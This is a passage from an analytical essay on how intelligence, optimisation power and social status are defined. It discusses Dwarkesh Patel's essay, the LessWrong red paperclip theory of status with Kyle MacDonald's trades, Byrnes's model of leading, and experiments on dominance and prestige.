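The dispute returned in May 2026 with *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Patel recalled telling somebody that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

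Patel argued that political power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with you. In his view, Trump is powerful because he has authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel thought games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He also suggested that extreme power might correlate less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height, though he gave no figures for either correlation.

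The point about Stalin works against the short definition Patel gave, but it has less force against the 2008 versions. Stalin had a vast state's resources, so an equal-resources comparison would be with other people in the same office rather than with a physicist. Legg and Hutter's formula would include his policy's performance in environments where he had no party or police.

The Soviet Union had about 147 million people in 1926, so becoming its ruler scores about 27 bits if each of them had an equal chance. Whoever won would have scored the same, as with a flat that every applicant wants, so the score doesn't show that Stalin had great ability. One of Patel's readers made the related point that history happened only once and other driven people might have ended up in Stalin's place, so we learn little from the careers of those who won.

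In what seems the best reply to Patel, another reader argued that intelligence may contribute strongly to power, along with charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks, even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. The reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president.

A simple model shows how both claims can be true. Suppose power depends equally on four independent, normally distributed traits, one of which is intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and power is then 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science. Somebody with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, but on average only about 2.4 above in intelligence, which is an IQ of roughly 136. In a population of a million, nearly 9,000 people would be more intelligent than that, and almost all of them would have less power.

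So intelligence could have a large effect on power even though physicists don't run the world, but the model doesn't show that it does. Two of Patel's readers, neither of whom had any evidence, disagreed even about the direction of the effect in a single case. One asked whether Trump would be more effective with 10 more IQ points, and the other guessed that he would have been much worse at gaining power, because his appeal relies on instinct.

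Some of the disagreement is about which abilities to call intelligence. Patel contrasts skill in abstract reasoning with the authority that gets people to cooperate. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* counts much of what we call charm as social intelligence, which would make many politicians more intelligent than they seem. But this doesn't mean all their power comes from intelligence, since some of it, such as the power to sign bills into law, comes with the office.

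### Individuals and groups

Patel thought intelligence mattered more for groups than for individuals. He cited the economist Garett Jones, who says that individual IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. Patel's explanation was that intelligence benefits other people as well as its owner, since smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

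The national figures are weaker evidence than they look. Rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores, so prosperity probably causes some of the correlation with IQ. Trevithick's case doesn't depend on these figures. His work was of great value to others but earned him little, so his wealth was a poor guide to his ability.

Patel concluded that automated firms would outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, and that it was wrong to picture a single AI outthinking everyone. A reader replied that outcompeting and outthinking were hard to separate, since Amazon outcompetes other shops partly because, as an organisation, it thinks very hard about its supply chain.

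A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that human power depends on coordination but denied that this limits machines in the same way. People have different abilities and have to combine them, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one capable AI could share the same goals and might need no such leader. The reply also argued that the groups with the greatest collective intelligence generally get their way if they have the physical means to use it. That condition concedes much of Patel's point, since a group needs access to land, machines or money before its intelligence can achieve much.

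### Optimisation power as power

The examples of the password and Stalin are strong objections to inferring intelligence from success, but they don't show that optimisation power differs from power. The commenter who invented the fool with the password said that the fool had more optimisation power than Einstein, and Hanson likewise assumed in his original remark that wealth and power produce improbable results. If we count everything an agent can use, including its money and friends, its capacity to get what it wants is very close to what social theorists call "power to".

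Yudkowsky himself thought this broader capacity was what mattered for some purposes. He wrote in *Optimization* that we can discuss whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale using only the idea of a powerful optimisation process, without deciding whether the AI is "really intelligent".

The commenter who distinguished intelligence from resources proposed measuring this capacity by contest, with two agents that have incompatible goals placed in the same world. If the world reliably ends up as the first agent wants, the first has more optimisation power. He hoped that each agent could have a single score, and that the agent with the higher score would win whenever the gap was large enough. Another commenter pointed out that contests can go in a circle, as they sometimes do between predators. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can predict all three results.

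One person can also have a lot of one kind of power and little of another. *Three Notions of "Power"* describes Zhu Di, who was emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own. According to the essay, this suggests that his authority gave him little bargaining power. The essay contrasts him with Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Systrom commanded very few people, but he presumably received a great deal of money, which the essay treats as the most direct form of bargaining power.

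If the emperor cared more about the submission than about the goods he gave, he may have got what he wanted in exchange for things he could easily spare. To judge whether he bargained badly, we would need to know how much he valued a public act of submission relative to those goods.

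## 2010: status defined as general-purpose optimisation power

A natural explanation for Zhu Di's generosity is that he was trying to gain status. Contributors to the discussion site LessWrong often explained people's behaviour this way, but Morendil (2010) pointed out in *The many faces of status* that they had no agreed meaning for the word. Morendil found 316 uses of "status" on the site, nearly twice as many as for "many worlds", an interpretation of quantum mechanics that was an important topic there.

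Morendil thought that anyone who explains something by status should be able to say, without using the word, what that explanation leads us to expect. Otherwise status can explain anything. A commenter noted that if a man behaves in a way that contradicts our idea of his status, we can call it "countersignalling", meaning that he is secure enough to do without the usual signs of rank. This feels like an explanation even though we failed to predict what he did.

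### Wolves, mountaineers and schoolteachers

People discussing status on LessWrong often cited *Impro*, a 1979 book by the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone. Johnstone wrote that social animals, from woodlice to humans, confront each other until they settle a pecking order, then stop fighting unless one of them tries to change it. Morendil therefore looked first at dominance hierarchies, especially the "alpha male". He found that David Mech, a leading researcher on wolves, had turned against the term. Mech wrote in 2000 that young wolves become "alphas" simply by breeding, and that the label adds no information because any parent dominates its young.

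Morendil also argued that primates' social lives vary too widely for us to learn much about our own from them. His example was bonobos, because he believed the females had no hierarchy among themselves. The example was weak, since his source was the first page Google returned and a commenter soon found research that mentioned an alpha female. Another commenter thought it hardly mattered, since we can study human behaviour directly.

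Morendil took three more candidates from Weber's distinctions: wealth, power and prestige. Wealth and power change too slowly to fit. Johnstone described people raising their status within a single conversation, which rarely makes anyone richer or more powerful. Prestige can change faster, but it didn't fit either, because Johnstone saw status as a see-saw on which one person can rise only if the other sinks. A mountaineer gains prestige when news of her climb gets home, without lowering anyone or being there.

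That left self-esteem. Johnstone remembered three of his schoolteachers. One twitched, went red and couldn't keep order. Another terrified the class. The third was much loved and never punished anybody, but he kept excellent discipline. He could joke with his pupils and then silence them. Morendil suggested that this teacher was skilled at raising and lowering his own and his pupils' self-esteem, and that everybody could gain from such exchanges.

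One reader replied that self-esteem was a vaguer idea than status, because people can generally agree on who has high status in a given situation. Morendil asked whether they would still agree after controlling for every visible sign of wealth, power and prestige. He also recalled a party game in which each player wears a playing card on the forehead, visible only to the others. Players mingle, treat one another according to the cards, then line up in what they think is the right order. If they get it right, they must have learned their rank from how people treated them. Morendil couldn't remember how well the game had worked. Even a perfect line would show only that people can convey a rank they already know, not how they decide on one without cards.

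### Controlling the group

In the discussion of *The many faces of status*, another contributor, Kaj Sotala, cited a book on group dynamics that defines status as the ability to control the group. Somebody with high status can choose what the group talks about, what tone it uses, and how much attention each member gets. On this view, a woman who brings up her interesting medical problem is trying to take control of the conversation.

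A commenter answered that people can influence a group without having status, for example by poisoning people or planting bombs. In a milder example, a man who is publicly scolded for littering discourages everyone else from doing it, but not because they look up to him. Somebody else recalled a pagan group that met at irregular times. A high-status member used to phone everyone about the next meeting, but only because a low-status member reminded that person to do it. The low-status member moved away, which was one reason the group eventually dissolved.

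The idea of optimisation power easily excludes the man who drops litter, since he wasn't trying to make anybody tidier, but it doesn't exclude the bomber or the member who gave the reminders, who may both have got exactly what they wanted.

Sotala accepted that his definition was inadequate. Morendil thought it was basically right but needed a theory of how people exchange one kind of power for another, an idea he had come across years earlier in Jerry Weinberg's book *Becoming a Technical Leader*. In July 2010 they published what they called the red paperclip theory of status.

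### From bombs to status

Morendil and Sotala began with Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation power. Their first premise was that an outcome is evidence of an agent's power if it was improbable and ranks high in the agent's preferences.

By this standard, a bomber who wants to stop a meeting and succeeds has power. But a bomb is useful for very few goals, and won't get the bomber's friend elected to the committee or persuade the neighbours to repaint the stairs. Somebody with high status can move a group towards many different goals, and Morendil and Sotala took this versatility to be the difference between status and power.

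They supported it with an analogy to intelligence. A chess computer plays superbly but can do nothing else, so we hesitate to call it intelligent, because we keep that word for an ability that works across many kinds of problem. In the same way, they argued, "status" is our word for a general ability to get results through groups. They defined it as "a measure of general purpose optimization power in complex social domains". They treated "status" and "power" as interchangeable for their purposes, so by "status" they meant influence, not respect.

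The first premise needs the same caution as the auditor's inference about the mayor's nephew. The premise about generality adds something that a score in bits leaves out. Suppose Ana's association will vote on ten proposals, each with an even chance of going the treasurer's way without her help. All ten go her way, so the treasurer scores 1 bit for each, or 10 bits in total. A hoaxer, whose only goal is to have the summer party cancelled, succeeds by phoning in a bomb threat. The baseline probability of cancellation was 1/1,024, so he also scores 10 bits, but only the treasurer has anything like status on the new definition. To measure status, we would need a list of goals and some way to weigh them, and Morendil and Sotala gave neither.

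The bomb example also depends on the bomb going off. An explosion serves few purposes, but a credible threat of one can serve many. A gang that everybody fears can demand money, silence and jobs for its friends, so it has high status under the 2010 definition. People who count dominance as a form of status will find this reasonable, but those who think of status as respect will not.

### Fourteen trades

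The theory is named after the trades of Kyle MacDonald, a 26-year-old Canadian who started with a red paperclip and traded up until he had a house. According to ABC News' *How to Turn a Paper Clip Into a House* (2006), he advertised the paperclip on Craigslist on 12 July 2005, made his first trade two days later and got the house with his 14th. The Town of Kipling, Saskatchewan, which gave him the house, dates that trade to 12 July 2006.

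He traded the paperclip for a fish-shaped pen, then traded in turn for a doorknob, a camping stove, a generator, a beer keg with a neon sign, a snowmobile, a trip to the village of Yahk in British Columbia, a van, a recording contract, a year's rent in Phoenix, an afternoon with the rock singer Alice Cooper, a snow globe, a part in a film and finally the house.

The people who traded with him were not fools, because they wanted different things.

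| MacDonald gave | He received | What the other side wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Doorknob | Camping stove | A knob for an espresso machine, and one stove fewer to move |
| Van | Recording contract | Transport for a musician's equipment |
| Snow globe | Film role | An addition to a collection of 6,500 snow globes |
| Film role | House | Attention for a small town worried about losing population |

Morendil and Sotala saw the same process in social life. In their account, *power conversions* start from basic social behaviour such as dominance, grooming and courting. People who are good at office politics turn rapport and trust into a senior position, which they can turn into money and then other kinds of power. The more kinds of power a person can handle, and the better she is at exchanging them, the more goals she can reach.

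Conversion therefore explains how social power becomes general. A doorknob has few direct uses, but its owner can get almost anything with it if they can find enough people willing to trade. Status would work the same way. Being liked by a few colleagues achieves little by itself, but it could eventually lead to a house.

### How publicity came in

The early trades needed little publicity. Bergstein reported for the Associated Press in 2006 that an artist in Seattle offered the doorknob "on a lark" after happening to see the advertisement. The man with the spare stove was already a keen user of Craigslist's barter section.

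Bergstein thought the project's "grassroots purity" might have suffered once MacDonald had the snowmobile. By then his blog was attracting attention, and a Canadian television programme invited him on. When asked if there was anywhere he wouldn't go to trade, he named Yahk, a hamlet in the Rockies. A snowmobiling magazine then offered him a trip there in exchange for the snowmobile. The Village Voice's *Trading Up* also places the change after the sixth trade, when he was well enough known online to attract much bigger offers.

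Publicity mattered most at the end. The Independent's *Canadian blogger trades up from paperclip to a house* (2006) describes how the actor Corbin Bernsen heard MacDonald on the radio in Los Angeles and offered him a part in a film. MacDonald didn't want to accept until he had something Bernsen could use, so he kept the offer off his blog while he looked. He traded the year's rent for the afternoon with Cooper, then bewildered his readers by trading the afternoon for a snow globe, because Bernsen collected them.

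Kipling's development co-ordinator, Bert Roach, had heard about the trades and suggested that the town try to lure MacDonald there. The town bought an empty house to offer him, and promised to put up a giant red paperclip by the highway and hold a talent contest for the film role, with entrants donating to charity and to the parks department. The town was plainly paying for MacDonald's story as well as for a part in a film, and a stranger offering the same part would very probably not have got a house.

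By that point, MacDonald also had fame, which isn't on the list of trades. He had traded away the snowmobile, the van and the rest, but he kept his fame, and it grew with each trade.

A simple model shows how much a larger audience could help MacDonald. Suppose each person who considers one of his objects has a one in five chance of making an acceptable offer. If ten people consider each object, he gets at least one acceptable offer about 89% of the time. He needs this to happen 14 times in a row, and the probability of that is only about 20%. If publicity brings in thirty people each time, the probability rises to about 98%.

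### What the house says about MacDonald

When a reader questioned the theory, Morendil replied that the house was an improbable outcome and was evidence of MacDonald's "ability to do... something".

We can rule out that MacDonald chose his goal afterwards, because The Phoenix quotes a message he wrote on the day he began, saying he would go on trading "until I get a house. Or an Island." His Craigslist advertisement didn't mention a house because he was afraid of seeming flaky. The goal was broad, since any house in any place would do, and he told ABC News that he had never been to Kipling. Even so, few people who start with a paperclip can expect to own a house a year later.

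In Marginal Revolution's *One Red Paper Clip* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen compared MacDonald's trades with getting a job instead. MacDonald had worked at the trades for a full year, and houses like his sold for about $50,000. Cowen asked why such a smart and able person hadn't simply got a good job and bought one.

The two comparisons give very different scores. If one in a million people with a paperclip and no plan would get a house within a year, MacDonald scores 20 bits. If one in ten people with his abilities could have got a house that cheap by working and borrowing for a year, he scores 3.3 bits. Both probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Judging by Bergstein's account, the second probability shouldn't be too high, because MacDonald was living on odd jobs, shared his flat with three other people and knew that he couldn't afford a house.

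Cowen also assumes in his question that MacDonald wanted only the house. MacDonald told ABC News that it would be "cool" to get one by playing a children's trading game instead of taking a job. If he preferred trading for a house to buying one, a year of hard work could not have given him anything as good, and the lower score is wrong.

Trading for the snow globe is better evidence of MacDonald's skill than getting the house. Someone who always took the most valuable offer would never have swapped a year's rent for an afternoon with a singer, or the afternoon for a snow globe. MacDonald made both trades, which looked like losses, because he had a particular third trade in mind. His goal predicts his trades better than any rule about prices does, just as the cat's goal predicts that it will take the stairs when Ana shuts the window.

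His gift for publicity is harder to judge. He had promoted products at trade shows, and Bergstein thought he had a knack for it. But when people asked him how he had stirred up so much interest, he said "I have no idea", according to Wikipedia's *One red paperclip*. ABC News' *Man Trades Up From Paper Clip to House* (2006) quotes him as saying he had been "frantically worried" he wouldn't succeed. Reporters presumably liked the story partly because it was new, which would help the first person to try it far more than later imitators.

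Getting one house also doesn't show that MacDonald had status in the sense Morendil and Sotala proposed, because their definition requires an ability to reach many different goals and he reached one. The trades illustrate how conversion works, but to learn whether his power was general, we would have to see what else he could have got people to do, such as elect him mayor of Kipling.

### Giving up influence to get something

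Morendil and Sotala thought that conversions could also explain cases in which people seem to gain by having less status. In an exercise from Johnstone's *Impro*, an angry person accuses somebody of reading his letters. The culprit admits it, says he always does things like that, and calls himself a horrible person. The accuser finds it harder and harder to go on without feeling like a brute. Johnstone said that the culprit defends himself by lowering his status. This is puzzling if status is simply the ability to influence people, because the culprit seems to influence his accuser by giving up some of that ability.

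They answered that he trades general influence for a very narrow kind. He can make the scolding stop, but for a while he will have trouble getting his accuser to agree to anything else.

The puzzle disappears if a person can have more influence over one thing and less over another. The theory of conversions also claims that he gives up some of one to gain the other. One could test this by having some culprits grovel and others make an ordinary apology, and then having them all ask a favour. If those who grovelled were granted as many favours as the rest, they would have given up nothing. Morendil and Sotala reported no evidence of this kind.

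Another case is the needy person, whose incompetence and constant wish for help let him control somebody who cares about him. Morendil and Sotala said that he has low status because he has converted an ability to influence people in general into influence over one person.

This assumes that he had the general ability to begin with. A baby has great influence over its parents and never gave up influence over anybody else to get it. It is simpler to describe the needy person's position without asking how he got there. One rough way is to add up his influence over everyone else and compare the total with an ordinary neighbour's, in a building where each person has twenty others to influence. If the needy man has an influence of 0.9 over his carer and 0.05 over each of the other nineteen, his total is 1.85. A neighbour with an influence of 0.3 over each of the twenty has a total of 6.

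Controlling one person is also different from controlling one outcome. The letter-reader can get only one result from his accuser, whereas a devoted carer may do almost anything the needy man asks. If the carer is also the treasurer, the needy man may get his radiators mended, his friend's rent deferred and the meeting moved to a day that suits him. He would then have fairly general power through a single person, as royal favourites have often had. Under the 2010 definition, status depends on how many goals somebody can reach, so he might have high status after all.

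The last case, a visitor who hides some of his power, comes from "pick-up artists", men who study techniques for attracting women. A man joins a group of strangers and falsely tells them he can stay only five minutes. This limits his power to choose what they talk about, but it helps him win their trust and, through it, learn about the group. Morendil and Sotala concluded that too much power of one kind can get in the way of acquiring another.

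He can still stay as long as he likes, so he has only concealed his power, not given it up. This probably works because the others stop worrying about how to get rid of him. MacDonald did something similar when he left the house out of his advertisement. In both cases, people might have been warier of a small exchange if they had known where it was meant to lead.

### A prediction about manner

Morendil said that one of the theory's testable predictions is that "high status behaviours", such as a steady gaze or an air of command, gain nothing directly usable but make further exchanges possible. Nobody gets a house or a signature on a large contract just by holding someone's gaze and hinting. But a confident manner might get a seller a second meeting, where she could learn what the buyer needs. Morendil and Sotala therefore thought it meaningless to talk of "raising your status" by practising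 such behaviour, unless it leads to something else.

Taken literally, the prediction is false. A man with a commanding stare can get a seat on a crowded train, which he can use directly. The animals Johnstone describes settle their pecking order over food and mates, which are even more useful. In 2013, Sotala himself recommended Melting Asphalt's account of status as a kind of currency that people exchange for favours all the time. Even "please" and "thank you" grant a little status to whoever does the favour, so someone with status to give can get a favour in a single exchange.

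The prediction is more plausible for large gains, and researchers could test it on those. Two groups of sellers could make the same offer, one in a commanding manner and the other plainly. Morendil's view implies that both groups would sign about the same number of contracts at the first meeting, and that the commanding sellers would sign more only over the following months. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as "directly usable". Otherwise, if the commanding sellers did better on the first day, a defender of the theory could call their gains another form of power that had yet to be converted.

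## Objections to the status definition, and experiments on status and power

When Morendil and Sotala published their theory, some LessWrong readers liked the idea of power conversion but doubted that "status" was the right word for what it produced. Others thought a definition was the wrong thing to look for.

### A new meaning for an old word

One reader thought people normally use "status" for something closer to dominance, and asked Morendil and Sotala to pick another term. His example was a man who grovels until his accuser stops scolding him. Anyone watching would think less of him, so in the ordinary sense he has lost status. But he has got his way, so the reader expected Morendil and Sotala to say he had used his status, or even increased it.

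Another contributor answered that there was no disagreement, since Morendil and Sotala also thought that the man gave up status to get his way.

This answer works for the man who grovels, because people can get a result once by using up their ability to get more, as they do when they spend their savings. But in other cases the two meanings differ. Suppose the treasurer of Ana's association makes a fool of herself at the summer party. Her neighbours now respect her even less, but she still decides whose repairs come first. Her status has fallen in the ordinary sense but not by the 2010 definition.

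How much Morendil and Sotala changed the meaning of "status" depends on whose usage we compare theirs with. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) compared the word's usual meanings in several fields.

| Field | What "status" usually means |
|---|---|
| Social psychology and sociology | How much others respect or admire a person |
| Personality psychology | Much the same as power or dominance |
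| Biology and sociobiology | Usually dominance, occasionally prestige |
| Evolutionary psychology | How much unchallenged deference, influence, attention and access to resources a person receives |

The 2010 definition of status is further from how sociologists use the word than from how evolutionary psychologists use it. Giving a word a new meaning does no harm if everyone knows about it, but evidence about the old meaning may not apply to the new one. For instance, if researchers found that respected people sleep better, it wouldn't follow that influential people do.

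### How people perceive rank

A second reader thought that Morendil and Sotala should have asked how people judge the status of those around them and act on those judgements. He expected that people shown one photograph each of various businessmen, athletes and janitors would rank them by status in roughly the same order, even if they couldn't explain how.

Morendil replied that people would understand the word "status" differently, so any agreement might only show that they had interpreted it similarly. He added that they might be judging attractiveness, and he didn't expect them to agree on anything beyond that. He thought it more useful to explain how some people reliably get others to pay them large sums or carry out their orders.

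Cheng and colleagues later collected relevant ratings from 191 Canadian students, whom they put into 36 groups of four to six strangers. Each student first worked alone, ranking 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member of a high-scoring group would earn $5. Finally, the students rated one another from 1 to 7, including on whether each person "had high status".

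About 33% of the variation in these status ratings came from differences between the people being rated. The rest came from the raters' own habits, their relationships with particular people, and error. The figure is typically about 30% for very visible traits, such as extraversion. So the reader was right that people agree about status more than they would by chance, even after only 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues did not control for looks, so the students might have been judging those, as Morendil suspected. The figure for "led the task" was 64%, so the students agreed much more about who had led than about who had status.

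But the students' impressions of one another's influence correlated only 0.22 with how closely the group's answer matched each person's own. Even if we could explain perfectly who *seemed* influential in these groups, we would know little about whose opinions prevailed. Morendil and his critic were therefore asking different questions, and answering one may not help much with the other.

Critics continued to complain about vague explanations based on status. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, somebody suggested that people avoid thinking openly about status because it looks better to do things for their own sake. A critic replied that talking about status and not talking about it would then both count as evidence that it matters. By Bayes' rule, if talking about status makes a theory more probable, silence must make it less probable. The first writer answered that he believed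 status mattered for another reason: it helped explain why people sometimes abandon their values without any philosophical reason. Somebody else thought that competing values and instincts explained most such cases.

### Must one person's gain be another's loss?

As Morendil and Sotala define status, one person can gain it without anybody else losing it, which Johnstone's see-saw implies is impossible. Suppose Ana wants the association to build a bicycle shed and the treasurer wants a new boiler. Without their efforts, each project would have a 1/8 chance of going ahead. If the association can afford only one, whoever gets her project scores 3 bits and the other scores 0. If they instead win a grant that pays for both, each scores 3 bits without the other losing any.

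Even when two people want opposite things, their scores don't add up to a fixed total. Suppose a neighbour wants no shed. If the association builds it, Ana scores 3 bits and the neighbour scores 0. If it doesn't, the neighbour scores only 0.19 bits, because the shed was unlikely to be built anyway.

Rank, however, is zero-sum. If Ana rises from third place to second, somebody else has to drop, even if everyone can now get more done than before. People who think of status as rank will therefore expect one person's gain in status to be another's loss, while people who think of it as a capacity have no reason to expect this.

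### Whose preferences prevail

In 2024, Steven Byrnes, a researcher interested in how the brain produces social behaviour, published a two-part account of status that starts from everyday disagreements. In *Social status part 1/2*, he defines one person as "mostly leading" another if her preferences are a better guide to what will actually happen. He illustrates this with two colleagues, Alice and Beth, who have to order food for a meeting. They act as if they were maximising a weighted average of their utility functions,

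*w* × *U*(Alice) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(Beth),

where *w* is the share of the leading that Alice does.

| | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 3 | 4 |
| Value to Beth | 5 | 2 |
| Average if they lead equally | 4 | 3 |
| Average if Alice leads 90% | 3.2 | 3.8 |

When Alice and Beth are equals, they order pizza because Beth cares more about the choice. If Alice is the boss and Beth an intern, they order sushi. With these numbers, Alice gets her way only if she does more than 75% of the leading. Leading is zero-sum in this model because their shares must add up to 100%.

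The model requires us to compare how strongly two people want things. Multiplying Alice's numbers by 1,000 wouldn't change the preferences they represent, but it would make the pair order sushi in both cases. Byrnes's main answer is that people are similar enough for us to say, roughly, that Beth wants pizza more than Alice wants sushi.

He adds that we could still detect changes in leading without such comparisons. Suppose a boy who gives a bully his lunch money every day suddenly refuses. He may be unusually hungry, or he may have decided to stand up for himself. We can tell which by seeing how he reacts when the bully mocks his freckles instead, because he will object only if he has decided to stand up for himself. Ana used the same method when she shut the window to learn what the cat wanted.

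Byrnes had previously tried an account closer to respect. In *Valence and social status*, he linked a person's status to how favourably other people feel when they think about that person. One reader objected that if a society's laws discriminated heavily against a group, its members would have low status even if nearly everyone thought well of them. After criticism, Byrnes started again almost from scratch.

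In *Social status part 2/2*, he defines status as a shared, unspoken understanding of how much someone can lead in a particular setting without meeting resistance. This fits the reader's example better, since discriminatory laws limit how much people can do before an official stops them. The definition comes from *Making yourself small*, a 2018 blog post by a writer called Helen, which separates having status from using it. A good therapist has high status but mostly lets the client lead. An unpopular boy who trembles as he stands up to a bully is trying to lead despite his low status.

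Byrnes keeps the idea that we recognise influence by comparing what people want with what happens, but he doesn't ask how improbable the result was or require status to be general. For example, a tourist may follow her guide without question through a confusing subway and then object when the guide makes racist jokes.

His definition also requires other people to go along with being led. This excludes the hoaxer who gets the summer party cancelled, because his neighbours would resist if they knew what he was doing. It doesn't exclude a feared gang, because fear stops people from resisting. The man who grovels loses status, and his accuser stops because neither of them wants the scolding to continue, so neither has to prevail over the other.

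Byrnes uses game theory to explain why these understandings last. Suppose Ana and the treasurer both expect the treasurer to do 70% of the leading. Ana would prefer half, but if she insisted on it, they would quarrel and both be worse off. An even split would be just as stable if both expected it. Because many arrangements are stable, history and custom can determine which one people settle on.

People can also clash when neither is trying to outrank the other. In one of Byrnes's examples, a mother gently asks her 30-year-old daughter to break up with her girlfriend, and the daughter is furious. The mother wants perhaps 10% of the say in the decision, but the daughter feels entitled to all of it. Knowing only which of them ranks higher would not explain the quarrel.

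Byrnes thinks people take offence when somebody leads more than they expect. A commenter objected that people are also offended by insults they hear about later, when nobody was leading them. The commenter thought people were offended by the threat to their status. The objection seems to be a problem for Byrnes's explanation of offence but not for his definition of status, since gossip can change how much other people will let someone lead.

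### Respect and resources

*Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations", and status as how much others respect or admire a person or group. Like these, social psychologists' definitions of power and status often don't mention whether anyone gets their way. Control is asymmetric if one side depends on the other more than the reverse. For example, a manager who chooses people for an important project has power only over employees who want to work on it, and has less power over them if they could find similar work elsewhere.

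Magee and Galinsky deliberately leave influence out of their definitions of power and status. If "power" meant influence, powerful people would be influential by definition, and researchers couldn't ask when power fails to give people influence. The same objection applies to Morendil and Sotala's definition of status.

They also argue that nobody can measure a *capacity* to influence people without measuring the influence itself. This argument is weaker, because we can learn that a kind of glass is fragile by breaking a few samples, and then correctly call unbroken glasses of that kind fragile too.

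Morriss might object that defining power as control over resources commits the vehicle fallacy, which is to equate power with the resources behind it. The definition largely avoids this, because a resource counts only if somebody else wants it and can't easily get it elsewhere. But a person can control something others need and still be too timid or clumsy to get anything for it, so "power" in this sense is not quite an ability to bring things about.

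Several people in Ana's life show how the definitions differ.

| | Respect | Control over resources | General influence, as defined in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest tenant, whose advice nobody follows | High | Low | Low |
| Tiresome treasurer | Low | High | Fairly high |
| Clerk who could rig the draw | Low | High, over applicants | Depends on what applicants would do for a flat |
| Hoaxer | Low | Low | Low |

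Magee and Galinsky expect both mismatches to cause trouble. People like the oldest tenant will struggle in negotiations, where what they can offer matters more than how much others admire them. Others may think people like the treasurer don't deserve their position and may judge them harshly for it.

Status and power can also produce each other. Colleagues may trust a respected employee with a budget, which gives her power. The resources she already controls may also become more valuable because they belong to someone her colleagues respect. Power gives people status only if others respect them for having it, and people who abuse their power may lose that respect.

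This resembles power conversion, except that the employee keeps her colleagues' respect when they give her the budget, whereas MacDonald had to give up the doorknob to get the stove. Some conversions do work like trades. *Understanding Status* (2014) uses the term "status transactions" for exchanges of one form of status for another. A LessWrong reader gave the example of celebrities who let shocking behaviour become public. He thought they gave up some respectability for name recognition, which they then used to sell their next project.

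### Fear and respect in small groups

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people gain rank through force or through usefulness. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* describes conflict theories, which hold that harming others, or threatening to, is both necessary and sufficient for status, and that being valued by others is neither. Competence theories hold that groups give influence to members who seem able to help, and that bullying doesn't work. Cheng and colleagues thought that both routes work, and tested this on their groups of students.

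They measured dominance with eight statements, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and prestige with another eight, such as "I respect and admire him/her". To measure actual influence, they compared each student's private ranking of the 15 items with the ranking the group later agreed on:

influence = −Σ | student's rank for the item − group's rank for the item |.

A student who ranked the items exactly as the group did would score 0. The average score was about −38, a gap of roughly two and a half places per item.

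| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as other members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers saw it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence on the group's ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Being liked by other members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, and each predicted influence after Cheng and colleagues controlled for the other. This contradicts competence theories, which predict that dominance will not help, and conflict theories, which predict the same of prestige. In a second experiment, people who wore an eye tracker while watching clips of the discussions looked more at students high in either dominance or prestige.

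These results count against treating respect and influence as the same thing, because students could seem influential without others respecting or liking them. But the evidence about actual influence is much weaker than the evidence about impressions, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

The measure of actual influence also has the problem that Dahl had with his senators. A student who sat silently while the others came to share his view without his help would score as highly as one who persuaded them. Students who knew a lot about space might have earned respect and also started closer to the right answer, which could produce a correlation between prestige and "influence" even if they persuaded nobody. The students rated one another after the discussion, so they may also have come to respect those whose views had won.

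There was also little fear to study, since the average dominance rating was 2.3 out of 7. The results may therefore apply more to mild pushiness than to threats. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich conclude in their review, *Dominance in Humans*, that growing evidence shows dominance is important in people and separate from prestige. Cheng and Henrich also helped run the experiments with students, so the review is not an independent check on those results.

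People may also follow somebody for reasons other than fear or respect. Byrnes imagines a nervous worker who has to help carry an expensive machine through a narrow doorway. He lets a confident colleague take charge because she will get most of the blame if they drop it. In Cheng and colleagues' groups, dominance and prestige together explained 84% of the variation in how influential students seemed, but only 12% in their actual influence. Other reasons for following someone, as well as luck, could explain much of the rest.

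### Power without respect

In Cheng and colleagues' groups, fear and respect developed during the discussion. An experimenter can instead assign power and respect separately, which makes it easier to tell their effects apart. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) did this with 213 American undergraduates. They told the students that each would work with an unseen partner in an imaginary consulting firm.

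Half the students had the role of "Idea Producer" and read that other students admired people in that role. The rest were "Workers", who did jobs such as checking for typing errors and whom other students supposedly looked down on. Each student could choose tasks that a partner had to perform to enter a draw for $50. In the low-power condition, a partner who disliked the tasks could remove the student from the draw. In the high-power condition, the partner had no such control.

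The students could choose one or more of ten tasks. Other students had earlier rated five of the ten as more demeaning than the rest. These included barking like a dog and saying "I am filthy" five times. Students with high power and low status chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for those with high power and high status. Among students with low power, status made no clear difference.

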